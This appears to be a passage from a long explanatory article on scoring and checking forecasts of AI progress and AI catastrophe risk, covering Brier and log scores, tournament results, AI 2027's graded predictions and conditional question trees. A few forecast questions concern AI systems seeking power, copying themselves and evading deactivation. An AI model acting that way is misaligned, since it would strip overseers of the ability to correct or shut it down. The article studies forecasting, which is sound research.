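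The 25% for a takeover combines forecasts that differ widely. In odds, the highest is about 350 times the lowest. Lifland didn't publish the individual forecasts, so nobody else can calculate their arithmetic mean or median. Dropping the extreme forecasts can matter as much as the choice of average. In the example of five forecasters, dropping them lowers the arithmetic mean from 21% to 9%, but the geometric mean of odds only from 5.3% to 4.9%.

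The eleven forecasts also aren't independent, because most members had read or at least skimmed Carlsmith's report and the group had discussed it section by section over several weekly meetings. Lifland thought this preparation was a reason to trust them. When a reader pointed out that the Metaculus estimate was only 2–2.5%, he replied that probably fewer than a fifth of the people forecasting AI there had done comparable work. He may be right, but the reading could also have given the group a shared bias, which no pooling rule can separate from shared knowledge.

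Lifland's own estimate for a takeover was 35%, but he said that with more thought and discussion he could end up anywhere between 10% and 90%.

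## How resolved forecasts are scored, and how AI forecasts have done

Lifland thought his estimate could end up anywhere between 10% and 90%. No method of averaging can show which end is closer to the truth, but outcomes can for some questions. Nobody can yet score a forecast of extinction by 2100, but researchers have checked many forecasts about AI progress that have come due since 2022.

### Why honest forecasts score best

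The Brier score of a forecast *p* is (*p* − 1)² if the event happens and *p*² if it doesn't. Suppose someone's true credence is *q* but they report *p*. The score they expect is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster reports, and (*p* − *q*)² reaches its minimum of zero when they report exactly what they believe. The Brier score is therefore a *proper scoring rule*, which means forecasters expect their best score when they report their true credence.

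The logarithmic score is proper too. Written as a penalty, it is −ln *p* if the event happens and −ln(1 − *p*) if it doesn't. As the reported *p* rises, the expected penalty changes at the rate

(*p* − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

which is negative below *q* and positive above it, so the penalty is again lowest at *p* = *q*.

Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. Suppose a tournament penalized forecasters by the gap between forecast and outcome, without squaring it. Someone with a 5% credence in a disaster would expect a penalty of 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.095 for saying 5%, but only 0.05 for saying 0%. Under this rule, anyone who thinks a disaster is unlikely would expect a lower penalty for forecasting 0% than for reporting their actual credence.

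The two proper rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. If an event happens, forecasts of 1% and 0.01% get nearly the same Brier score (0.980 and 0.9998), but the logarithmic penalty doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. The logarithmic score is therefore also useful for checking whether a forecaster can tell a small risk from a tiny one.

### Calibrated but uninformative

An average Brier score combines three things:

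Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base uncertainty

Calculating them starts with sorting the questions into groups that received the same forecast. *Calibration error* is the squared gap between each group's forecast and how often its events happened, averaged over all the questions. *Discrimination* is the squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, *f*, averaged the same way. *Base uncertainty* is *f*(1 − *f*), which the forecaster can't affect.

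In this example, three people forecast the same 100 events, 20 of which happen. Bill and Clara rate the same 20 events as more likely than the rest. Of those 20, 12 happen, compared with 8 of the other 80.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 20% for all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Bill | 60% for 20 events, 10% for 80 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
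| Clara | 90% for 20 events, 30% for 80 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

Bill's discrimination, for instance, is 0.2 × (0.6 − 0.2)² + 0.8 × (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.04.

Anna is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't distinguish more likely events from less likely ones. Clara has the worst score even though she knows as much as Bill. Someone with access to Clara's record could correct her forecasts by reading 90% as 60% and 30% as 10%. Anna's forecasts can't be improved this way because she gives every event the same number.

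### Metaculus on AI questions

Brier scores are easy to misread. One critic claimed that Metaculus's crowd forecasts on AI were "near chance", based on a score of 0.237 for a small set of questions. In 2023 three Metaculus staff members, Mühlbacher, Scoblic and Aldred, scored the crowd's forecasts on all 64 yes-or-no AI questions that had resolved by then. The crowd got 0.207, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

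Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster expects a score of *p*(1 − *p*) on an event with probability *p*, which is worse than 0.207 for any event between about 30% and 70%. The three also simulated the crowd's scores assuming that every one of its probabilities was exactly right, and the crowd still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. The 64 questions are therefore too few to show whether the crowd was well or badly calibrated.

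However, always answering 50% is a weak baseline. If 29% of the questions had resolved yes, a forecaster who knew that frequency in advance and answered 29% every time would have scored about 0.206, the same as the crowd.

Metaculus also calculates a second forecast, which gives more weight to users with good records and extremises the result. This weighted forecast scored 0.182 on the same questions. For 88 numerical questions, the staff used a score that treats a forecast as a long series of yes-or-no questions ("Will the answer be below *x*?") and averages the Brier scores. The ordinary crowd forecast scored 0.096 and the weighted one 0.103. Spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range would have scored 0.172. The weighted forecast therefore did better than the ordinary one on the first set of questions and slightly worse on the numerical ones. In a comment, Metaculus attributed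 a similar gap in logarithmic scores to overconfidence, which extremising made worse.

Many of these questions were about company funding, new laws or the popularity of research fields. Mühlbacher and his co-authors warn that doing well on them overall doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular question about AI.

### Rare risks give little feedback

If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 0.1% gets a Brier score of 0.000001 and a forecast of 5% gets 0.0025. The second forecast is fifty times the first, but the two scores differ by much less than Anna's and Bill's did.

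A more sensitive comparison is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability that one forecast gave to what happened divided by the probability that the other gave to it. Suppose a forecaster claims that each of many risks has a 1% chance, while the true rate is 5%. Each disaster favours the 5% figure by 5 to 1. Each non-event favours the 1% figure, but only by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04 to 1. Likelihood ratios multiply across independent questions, so their logarithms add, and the average gain per question for the true figure is

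0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.01) + 0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.99) ≈ 0.041

To reach odds of 20 to 1 against the claimed 1%, the logarithms have to add up to ln 20, or about 3.0. That takes about 73 questions on average.

A critic could easily need more than 73 questions. If the true rate is 5%, there is about an even chance that 73 questions will produce three disasters or fewer. Three would give odds of only 7 to 1, while four would give 36 to 1. Recruiting more forecasters doesn't help, because a thousand people forecasting one event still have only one outcome to learn from.

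### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tried to get around this shortage by asking the same people about near and distant events. Its 169 participants answered questions on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, some resolving within a few years and others not until 2100. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Forecasting Research Institute, participants refined their forecasts in teams over four stages. For dates after 2030, the institute rewarded people for correctly predicting other participants' forecasts, since it couldn't wait for the outcomes.

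The table gives the median forecasts for AI. "Extinction" includes the population falling below 5,000, and "catastrophe" means over a tenth of humanity dies within five years.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
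| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For extinction by 2100, the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. But if humanity survives until then, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only

(1 − 0.0038) / (1 − 0.03) ≈ 1.03 to 1

so a whole century without extinction would hardly help us choose between them.

### Four surprises about AI

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the largest surprises were about AI. Language models did much better than participants expected on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). AI systems also reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The table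 shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Likelihood ratio for the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold level | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** | |

Multiplying the unrounded ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts. Someone who had thought the two groups equally credible about AI progress would now be more than 98% sure that the experts were the better guide.

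This treats the four outcomes as independent, but they clearly aren't. If language models improve faster than expected, they will probably do better at mathematics, exams and reading all at once.

A simplified version shows how much it matters whether the outcomes are independent. Suppose the experts gave each of four outcomes a 25% chance and the superforecasters gave each 10%. If the outcomes were independent, the experts' probability that all four would happen would be 2.5⁴, or about 39, times the superforecasters'. Now suppose both groups agreed that each outcome had an 80% chance if AI progress was fast and a 5% chance if it was slow, and that the outcomes were independent once the speed was known. They disagreed only about the chance of fast progress, which the experts put at about 27% and the superforecasters at about 7%. Each outcome would still have a 25% chance according to the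 experts and 10% according to the superforecasters, but the probability of all four would be about 11% for the experts and 2.7% for the superforecasters, a ratio of only about 4 to 1.

The experts still did better, but both groups did badly, since neither gave any of the four outcomes even a 50% chance.

On other questions, both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. In each of these cases the experts expected more technological progress than the superforecasters, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology.

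### Accuracy overall

Across all 38 questions, the groups of participants were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or at roughly the 3rd percentile.

However, individual participants did not beat two simple methods: assuming that nothing would change and extending the current trend. These methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. They would be much less useful for judging the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, where assuming no change means predicting that everyone survives.

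The median of the participants' forecasts was roughly one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. Even so, there was only weak evidence that the median forecasts beat the no-change method, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

The institute had also hoped to learn whose long-range forecasts to trust. It found that participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had close to zero correlation with their estimates of risks by 2100. Selecting only the most accurate participants would therefore not have clearly raised or lowered the estimate of AI risk.

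Short-range skill may still help with long-range questions. A score based on 38 questions depends a lot on luck, which pulls any correlation towards zero, and many of those questions had nothing to do with AI. People can also agree about how fast AI will improve but disagree about whether it will be dangerous. In a survey after the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100, assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median was 1%, up from 0.225% for extinction from AI without that assumption. Among the experts, it was 6%, up from 2%. So even if the superforecasters became certain that AGI was coming, most of the disagreement would remain.

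### Forecasts for 2025

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected forecasts from 421 people, most of whom it reached through its newsletter and social media. They were unusually worried about AI, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

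| Question | Level when they forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking challenges | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
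| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecast was nearly exact on research tasks and mathematics, too low on hacking and too high on software repairs. Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they would invite scrutiny. These forecasters may therefore have misjudged the companies' behavior as much as the models' abilities.

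The forecasts for revenue and public concern were much further off. Part of the revenue error came from the survey, because its starting figure of $4.7 billion used a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By December the real total was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. Even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

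The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave 60% to a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is

(0.4² + 0.35² + 0.7²) / 3 ≈ 0.26

which is slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Three questions can't say much about anyone's skill, particularly when one company decides the answers. But these questions are closer to catastrophic risk than the benchmarks are, and here the respondents were too slow to expect trouble.

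### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Alexander and two co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how AI might develop. In it, companies fully automate programming and then build superintelligence during 2027. The group included many specific figures for 2025, so it could grade the story afterwards in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026).

They measured how fast each quantity had moved compared with the story, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. They estimated an overall pace of about 0.65.

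OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The story had scores on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, so the gain was about a fifth of what was predicted. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of the predicted June.

The overall pace depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which grew mostly on schedule. The mean of all 15 is 0.75 and the median is 0.84. The authors preferred to average over categories because they thought computing power was weaker evidence of progress than what AI systems could do. They chose this method after seeing the results, though it produced the less flattering figure.

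Some of the errors were about where AI stood at the start. The authors later decided that they had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up AI research in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the story, so a low pace on this measure doesn't mean that AI systems hardly improved during the year. A graph of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete also contained a mistake. Progress was 0.66 times the pace in the published graph, but 1.04 times the pace implied by a central run of their model.

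If the rest of the story ran at a pace of 0.65, the automation of programming, which was about 21 months away in April 2025, would take about 32 months (21/0.65) and arrive at the end of 2027. Superintelligence, which was about 33 months away, would take about 51 months and arrive in mid-2029. The authors chose even later dates, mid-2028 and mid-2030, because they expected spending on computing power and the number of researchers to grow more slowly.

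The calculation assumes that one year of progress is enough to predict how quickly the later parts of the scenario will happen. Nothing in 2025 tested whether AI systems can suddenly accelerate research, or whether people would lose control of them if they did.

The authors judged most of their descriptive predictions to be on schedule too, but these are harder to grade. In the story, for example, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the authors now think the real lead was no more than two months. A reader objected that they hadn't said which company was in the lead. The authors also predicted that companies would update their models "frequently", which the reader had taken to mean every day or week.

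### The panel's early record

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) should eventually provide a much larger record. Its 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff at AI companies and policy specialists. They have answered monthly surveys since June 2025, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys and wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers.

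For numerical questions, panellists usually give a median and a 25th and 75th percentile. Researchers can check these once enough questions have resolved. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about a quarter of the results should be below their 25th percentile, half between the two percentiles, and a quarter above the 75th. A single result above the median is therefore no evidence of a mistake.

Many of the questions are about 2030 or 2040, so little of this record exists yet. An early check comes from the fourth survey, in November and December 2025, in which participants forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after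 the survey closed.

Luck may help explain why GPT-5.2 reached the median forecast for 2030 about five years early, which otherwise looks like a serious underestimate. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A model with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and a lucky score is more likely because the question counts the best result from any model.

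The panel's forecast for FrontierMath may also be too low. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected AI to reach 75% by 2030. In the AI Digest survey's figures, the best score rose from 24% to 40.7% during 2025. At that pace it would reach 75% around the start of 2028, though progress could slow if the remaining problems are harder.

Other forecasts may be too low because the survey gave experts starting figures that were too low. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030. The survey gave the current level as 2%, but a later version of the research behind that number put it at about 4%. Experts who assumed ninefold growth would have given a much higher answer from the newer figure. The revenue question had the same problem. AI changes so quickly that a starting figure can be out of date before the survey closes.

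The panel's experts and superforecasters have mostly agreed so far. When they differ, the experts tend to expect more progress, as they did about AI in the 2022 tournament. The panel has also begun to repeat questions, which lets researchers see how forecasts change as evidence comes in. Its eighth survey asked again about a topic from its first, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

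### From short questions to AGI

Resolved questions would be much more valuable if people who are accurate about next year's benchmarks were also accurate about AGI and its dangers. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, doubt that we can assume this. Language models drafted most of the review's text, and the researchers then checked and revised it.

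Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a track record of forecasting AGI, because it hasn't arrived. Someone may be well calibrated on whether a model will score above 90% on MMLU by a certain date but poorly calibrated on when AI will match human intelligence, which is further away and much harder to define. AI researchers know the subject but aren't necessarily good at forecasting, while the reverse is true of superforecasters, and there is no good evidence about how much weight to give each group. They also cite a 2015 study of 95 predictions about AI timelines, which found that experts' forecasts looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

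The RAND review doesn't test whether calibration on one kind of question carries over to another, but the AI Digest survey gives some relevant evidence. Its respondents' forecasts for the same year were nearly exact for FrontierMath but off by a factor of almost two for AI revenue. If accuracy about AI's abilities doesn't carry over to its revenue, there is little reason to assume that it carries over to human extinction.

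Some habits probably carry over to forecasts about AGI. A person whose 90% forecasts come true 60% of the time may well be overconfident about AGI too, and a good record makes such overconfidence less likely.

Resolved benchmark forecasts also do little to settle disagreements about timing. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI's suggested explanation is that two people can expect the same benchmark scores but disagree about what they mean. Both could correctly forecast next year's scores even if one thinks a high-scoring model will soon be able to do most jobs and the other expects AGI decades later because real work is much messier than a test.

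Forecasts can also change what happens, which complicates scoring. Sarma and colleagues note that optimistic forecasts about AI attract money and talent, which may speed up its development. Warnings could have the opposite effect. If a forecaster gives a disaster a 30% chance and a government prevents it because of the forecast, the forecaster gets a worse score than someone who said 1%.

AI systems might provide longer track records than people can, since they can answer thousands of questions. In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute counted 17 AI entries that ranked above superforecasters on a preliminary ForecastBench table, which covers questions generated from datasets. In another comparison that year, Metaculus's *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten professional forecasters did better than the leading bots on 99 questions that both groups answered. But even a perfect record on such questions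 would leave the same doubt about whether a bot's skill extends to forecasting AGI.

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, when researchers can check whether accuracy over three years predicts accuracy over eight. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this 1% and the experts 9%. A yes will favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a no will favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to 1 (99% against 91%).

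## How to check forecasts of events that have not happened

In 2030, researchers will be able to score forecasts of milestones like Bostrom's statement, but not forecasts of extinction by 2100, because the outcome will still be unknown. Meanwhile, critics can check whether a forecaster's numbers are consistent and whether the forecaster already expects to become more worried. They can also ask which nearer events would change the forecast, and measure how well the forecaster predicts other people's answers.

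### Numbers that can't all be true

Hickman's imaginary sceptic put the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but the sceptic's other estimates implied that a power-grid attack followed by a catastrophe was ten times as likely.

Practised forecasters make this mistake too. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, asked superforecasters and AI experts how various events would change their estimates of extinction risk, and found that people often gave impossible combinations at first. Their survey software checked each answer against the rule

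P(U) ≥ P(c) × P(U|c)

where U is AI-caused extinction by 2100 and c is the nearer event. Anyone who broke the rule had to reconsider. But the rule doesn't show which number is wrong. Hickman's sceptic could raise the total to 1 in 100,000, lower the chance of the attack from 1% to 0.1%, or lower the risk after it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000. The answers would then pass whether or not the sceptic had fixed the right one.

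Very worried people can make the opposite mistake. Someone whose risk estimate is 95% might also give a 20% chance to a research breakthrough that would lower it to 50%. The breakthrough case accounts for 0.2 × 50% = 10 of the 95 percentage points. The other 85 points would have to come from the 80% chance of no breakthrough, which would require an impossible risk of 106% in that case.

A reader can audit a published set of estimates in five steps:

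1. Write down the event, deadline and condition for each number.
2. Put the events in order from narrow to broad. Extinction can't be more probable than a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, and no event can be more probable by 2050 than by 2100.
3. Add up the outcomes that exclude each other. The total can't be above 100%, and it must be exactly 100% if the list covers every possibility.
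4. For each warning sign, multiply its probability by the risk if it appears. The result can't exceed the overall risk.
5. Work out the risk if the sign doesn't appear, and ask whether the forecaster would accept that number.

Step 2 also works on a group's medians, provided the same people answered both questions. If everyone gives the narrower event a probability no higher than the broader event's, the narrower event's median can't be higher either. Steps 3 to 5 need each person's own answers, because medians don't add or multiply the way one person's probabilities do.

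The 2022 tournament's medians for AI pass step 2. For both groups, they rise with each later deadline, and extinction is always less probable than catastrophe. But passing is only weak evidence that estimates are reliable. The public's median for extinction from AI is lower than its median for extinction from any cause, both in percentages and in the "1 in X" format, yet the AI median differs by a factor of 600,000 between the two formats.

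### Expecting to change your mind

Step 5 is often the most revealing. Suppose someone's risk estimate is 5% today. They give a warning sign a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and they would raise their estimate to 15% if it did. By Carlsmith's rule, today's credence has to equal the average of the credences they expect to hold later. If *r* is their estimate when no sign appears,

0.05 = 0.2 × 0.15 + 0.8 × *r*

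so *r* = (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.8 = 2.5%. Four years without the sign should halve their estimate. Someone who says that a quiet few years wouldn't reassure them at all, and that they would stay at 5%, really has an average of 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 5% = 7%. They should say 7% now.

The rule is about the average change, so you can follow it and still know which way your estimate will probably move. In this example the estimate has an 80% chance of falling by 2.5 points and a 20% chance of rising by 10 points, so the average change is zero.

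Carlsmith thinks many people break the rule because they accept a prediction about AI without feeling what it would be like for it to come true. Writing in 2023, he imagined someone who gives GPT-6 an 80% chance of being "scary smart". With such a model in front of them they would put the risk of doom at 50%, and otherwise at 10%. Their estimate should already be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Before GPT-6 is released, forecasters might guess that a scary-smart version would raise their estimate of AI risk only to 20%, which gives an overall estimate of 18%. When the model arrives and they jump to 50%, they will think they have learned something new, though they had expected a model like that.

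He found this mistake in his own report, which implied that when he saw real APS systems, he would feel about 92% sure things would turn out all right. He realised he expected to be much more frightened than that.

Carlsmith acknowledges that a person's future fear isn't always a good guide to what they should believe now. Someone with a phobia of flying knows that their estimate of the chance of a crash will jump once they board, but they shouldn't raise it in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self about AI because that self will have seen more evidence, but this is a judgment about himself that he can't derive from the arithmetic.

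Some people with low estimates should expect to become more worried. Carlsmith borrows an example from Katja Grace of AI Impacts, in which you are in a boat and think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will pass a sign saying so after one mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your risk of dying is 8%. Most likely you will reach the one-mile point, see no sign, and raise your estimate to 10%. In the same way, someone who thinks that AGI will probably arrive and probably be safe should expect their estimate of the risk to rise slightly as AGI gets closer. If it jumps from 8% to 50% without their having learned anything new about how dangerous AGI would be, their earlier estimate was wrong.

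The rule also limits how often a person can waver. A reader of Carlsmith's essay, *Predictable updating about AI risk*, worked this out for someone who moves back and forth between 20% and 30%. The chance of rising from 20% to 30% is at most 20/30, or two-thirds. The chance of falling back is at most 70/80, or seven-eighths, because the probability of no catastrophe has to rise from 70% to 80%. Ten round trips in a row therefore have a probability of at most

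(2/3 × 7/8)¹⁰ ≈ 0.5%

Carlsmith wrote in 2021 that his own estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. By the same reasoning, if only evidence moved his estimate, the probability of one round trip between those values would be at most 9%, and of two in a row less than 1%. Swings like these can't be responses to evidence. If he spent half his time at each end, he should report the average, 5.5%, which is close to the 5% he published.

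It is much harder to tell whether someone else is breaking the rule. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, two of seven superforecasters in McCaslin and colleagues' study roughly quadrupled their estimates of extinction risk, from 0.1% to 0.4% and from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs. Forecasters should never give more than a 25% chance that their own estimate will quadruple, but two in seven is only slightly more than that. A group whose estimates often rise and rarely fall probably started too low. But researchers would need independent surprises to show this, and these seven people had all lived through the same few months of AI news.

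### Finding the questions that matter

Most warning signs would barely change a forecast. Between May 2022 and October 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for better ones by asking people to build *conditional trees*, sets of nearer-term questions whose answers would most change the forecast of a distant outcome.

McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts, most of whom worked on AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. They asked each person to estimate the probability of extinction from AI by 2100, and then to name events at least 10% likely that would greatly change that estimate. Most interviewees described a path of increasingly worrying events at three dates. The team promised $1,000 to anyone whose interview produced one of the best questions.

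The interviewers and other question writers then turned the suggestions into 75 questions with precise conditions. One interviewee had worried that AI systems might lock large numbers of people out of some important part of life. The question based on this worry resolves yes if, by 2030, AI systems do any of several specific things, such as stopping at least 5% of a liberal democracy's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election.

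The researchers ranked the questions by *value of information*, which is how much a forecaster expects their logarithmic penalty on the distant question to fall if they learn the answer to the nearer one. In the example above, someone who honestly reports 5% expects a penalty of

0.05 × ln(1/0.05) + 0.95 × ln(1/0.95) ≈ 0.1985

If the warning sign appears, they will report 15% and expect a penalty of 0.4227. If it doesn't, they will report 2.5% and expect 0.1169. The average of these is

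0.2 × 0.4227 + 0.8 × 0.1169 ≈ 0.1781

so the value of information is 0.1985 − 0.1781 = 0.0204.

That number is hard to interpret alone, so the researchers divide it by the value of knowing for certain whether AI will cause extinction. A person who knew this would have no penalty, so the knowledge would be worth the full 0.1985. The warning sign is worth 0.0204 / 0.1985, or about 10% of that maximum. If the sign had only a 1% chance of appearing, it would be worth about 0.4% of the maximum, even though seeing it would still triple the person's estimate.

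Eight superforecasters and 11 experts rated the leading questions. The superforecasters had all put the risk of extinction at 1% or less and averaged 0.25%, while the experts averaged about 17%. In the table, "value" is the average percentage of the maximum.

| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters: chance | Superforecasters: value | Experts: chance | Experts: value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and the world's response does little to reduce the risk | 2050 | 6% | 6.3% | not asked | not asked |
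| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 16% | 3.6% | 37% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 33% | 1.7% | 17% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it seeks power | 2050 | 38% | 1.6% | 54% | 3.0% |
| Experts judge that small groups will be able to make extinction-level pathogens | 2030 | 39% | 1.4% | 25% | 0.2% |
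| Heavy AI investment, with alignment very hard and little political attention to safety | 2070 | 38% | 0.5% | 19% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and aligned | 2070 | 34% | 0.4% | 46% | 14.7% |

The superforecasters learned most from questions about actual harm, and the experts from questions about alignment. On average, the last question made the experts more worried and the superforecasters less worried, perhaps because the groups understood it differently. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took the absence of aligned AGI as a sign that there would be no AGI at all.

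The exact ranking deserves little weight. One superforecaster gave a 0.5% chance to the event in the question about shutting people out, but would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, which comes to 25% of the maximum. The other seven superforecasters averaged about 0.5% of the maximum. Neither group showed a statistically significant difference between any two questions' averages. The team had also included a 2030 question about AI systems buying goods on their own, picked at random from those that did badly in an earlier round. It ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions.

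McCaslin and colleagues also compared their questions with popular AI questions from forecasting sites. For questions due by 2030, theirs were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters. But the comparison favoured the new method. The team had chosen most of its own questions based on how these superforecasters and some stand-ins for the experts rated them in the earlier round, but chose the sites' questions for their popularity. The sites also weren't trying to find informative questions.

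None of the questions in the table has reached its deadline. Some can resolve yes early (a single shutdown of a power-seeking system would be enough for one of them), but none can resolve no before 2030. The researchers suggest surveying the participants again after the 2030 questions resolve, to see whether they change their estimates as much as they said they would.

Checking whether people revise their forecasts as they said they would would test how well they predict their own reactions. If someone says that a sign would move their estimate to 15%, and it does, they have predicted their reaction correctly, but the right estimate after that sign could still be 1% or 60%.

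### When sceptics and worriers work together

The eight superforecasters had already spent weeks debating AI risk in an *adversarial collaboration*, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project, which brought together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all experts. The institute found them through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

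The participants' task was to find questions, usually ones that would be settled by 2030, whose answers would most change each side's estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The project counted both extinction and a collapse lasting at least a million years as existential catastrophes. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued in writing and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

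The sceptics' median went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. The debate didn't cause all of this small change. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after GPT-4's release. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well.

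One of the best questions, which Karger described, was whether an independent body that tests AI models, such as METR, would find before 2030 that they could copy themselves and evade deactivation. A yes would make the sceptics more worried, while a no would make the concerned group less worried, because AI would have improved for years without showing these abilities. The median pair of opponents was 22.7 percentage points apart, and Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to reduce this gap by roughly 5%, to about 21.5 points.

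Part of the reason why the effect is so small is mathematical. Suppose two people agree on how likely a warning sign is. Each person's average future credence equals their present one, so the gap between them, in percentage points, can't be smaller on average than it is today. A sign can be expected to bring them closer only if they disagree about how likely it is to appear. For example:

| | Sceptic | Worrier | Gap |
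|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the sign appears | 20% | 40% | |
| Risk of catastrophe now | 1% | 21% | 20 points |
| Risk if the sign appears | 3% | 24% | 21 points |
| Risk if it doesn't | 0.5% | 19% | 18.5 points |

If the sign has a 30% chance of appearing, halfway between their estimates, the average gap afterwards is 0.3 × 21 + 0.7 × 18.5 = 19.25 points, a reduction of less than 4%. If it does appear, they end up slightly further apart. People who disagree about the end of the century also sometimes largely agree about the next few years. Rosenberg and colleagues note that experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament often gave similar forecasts of short-term AI developments.

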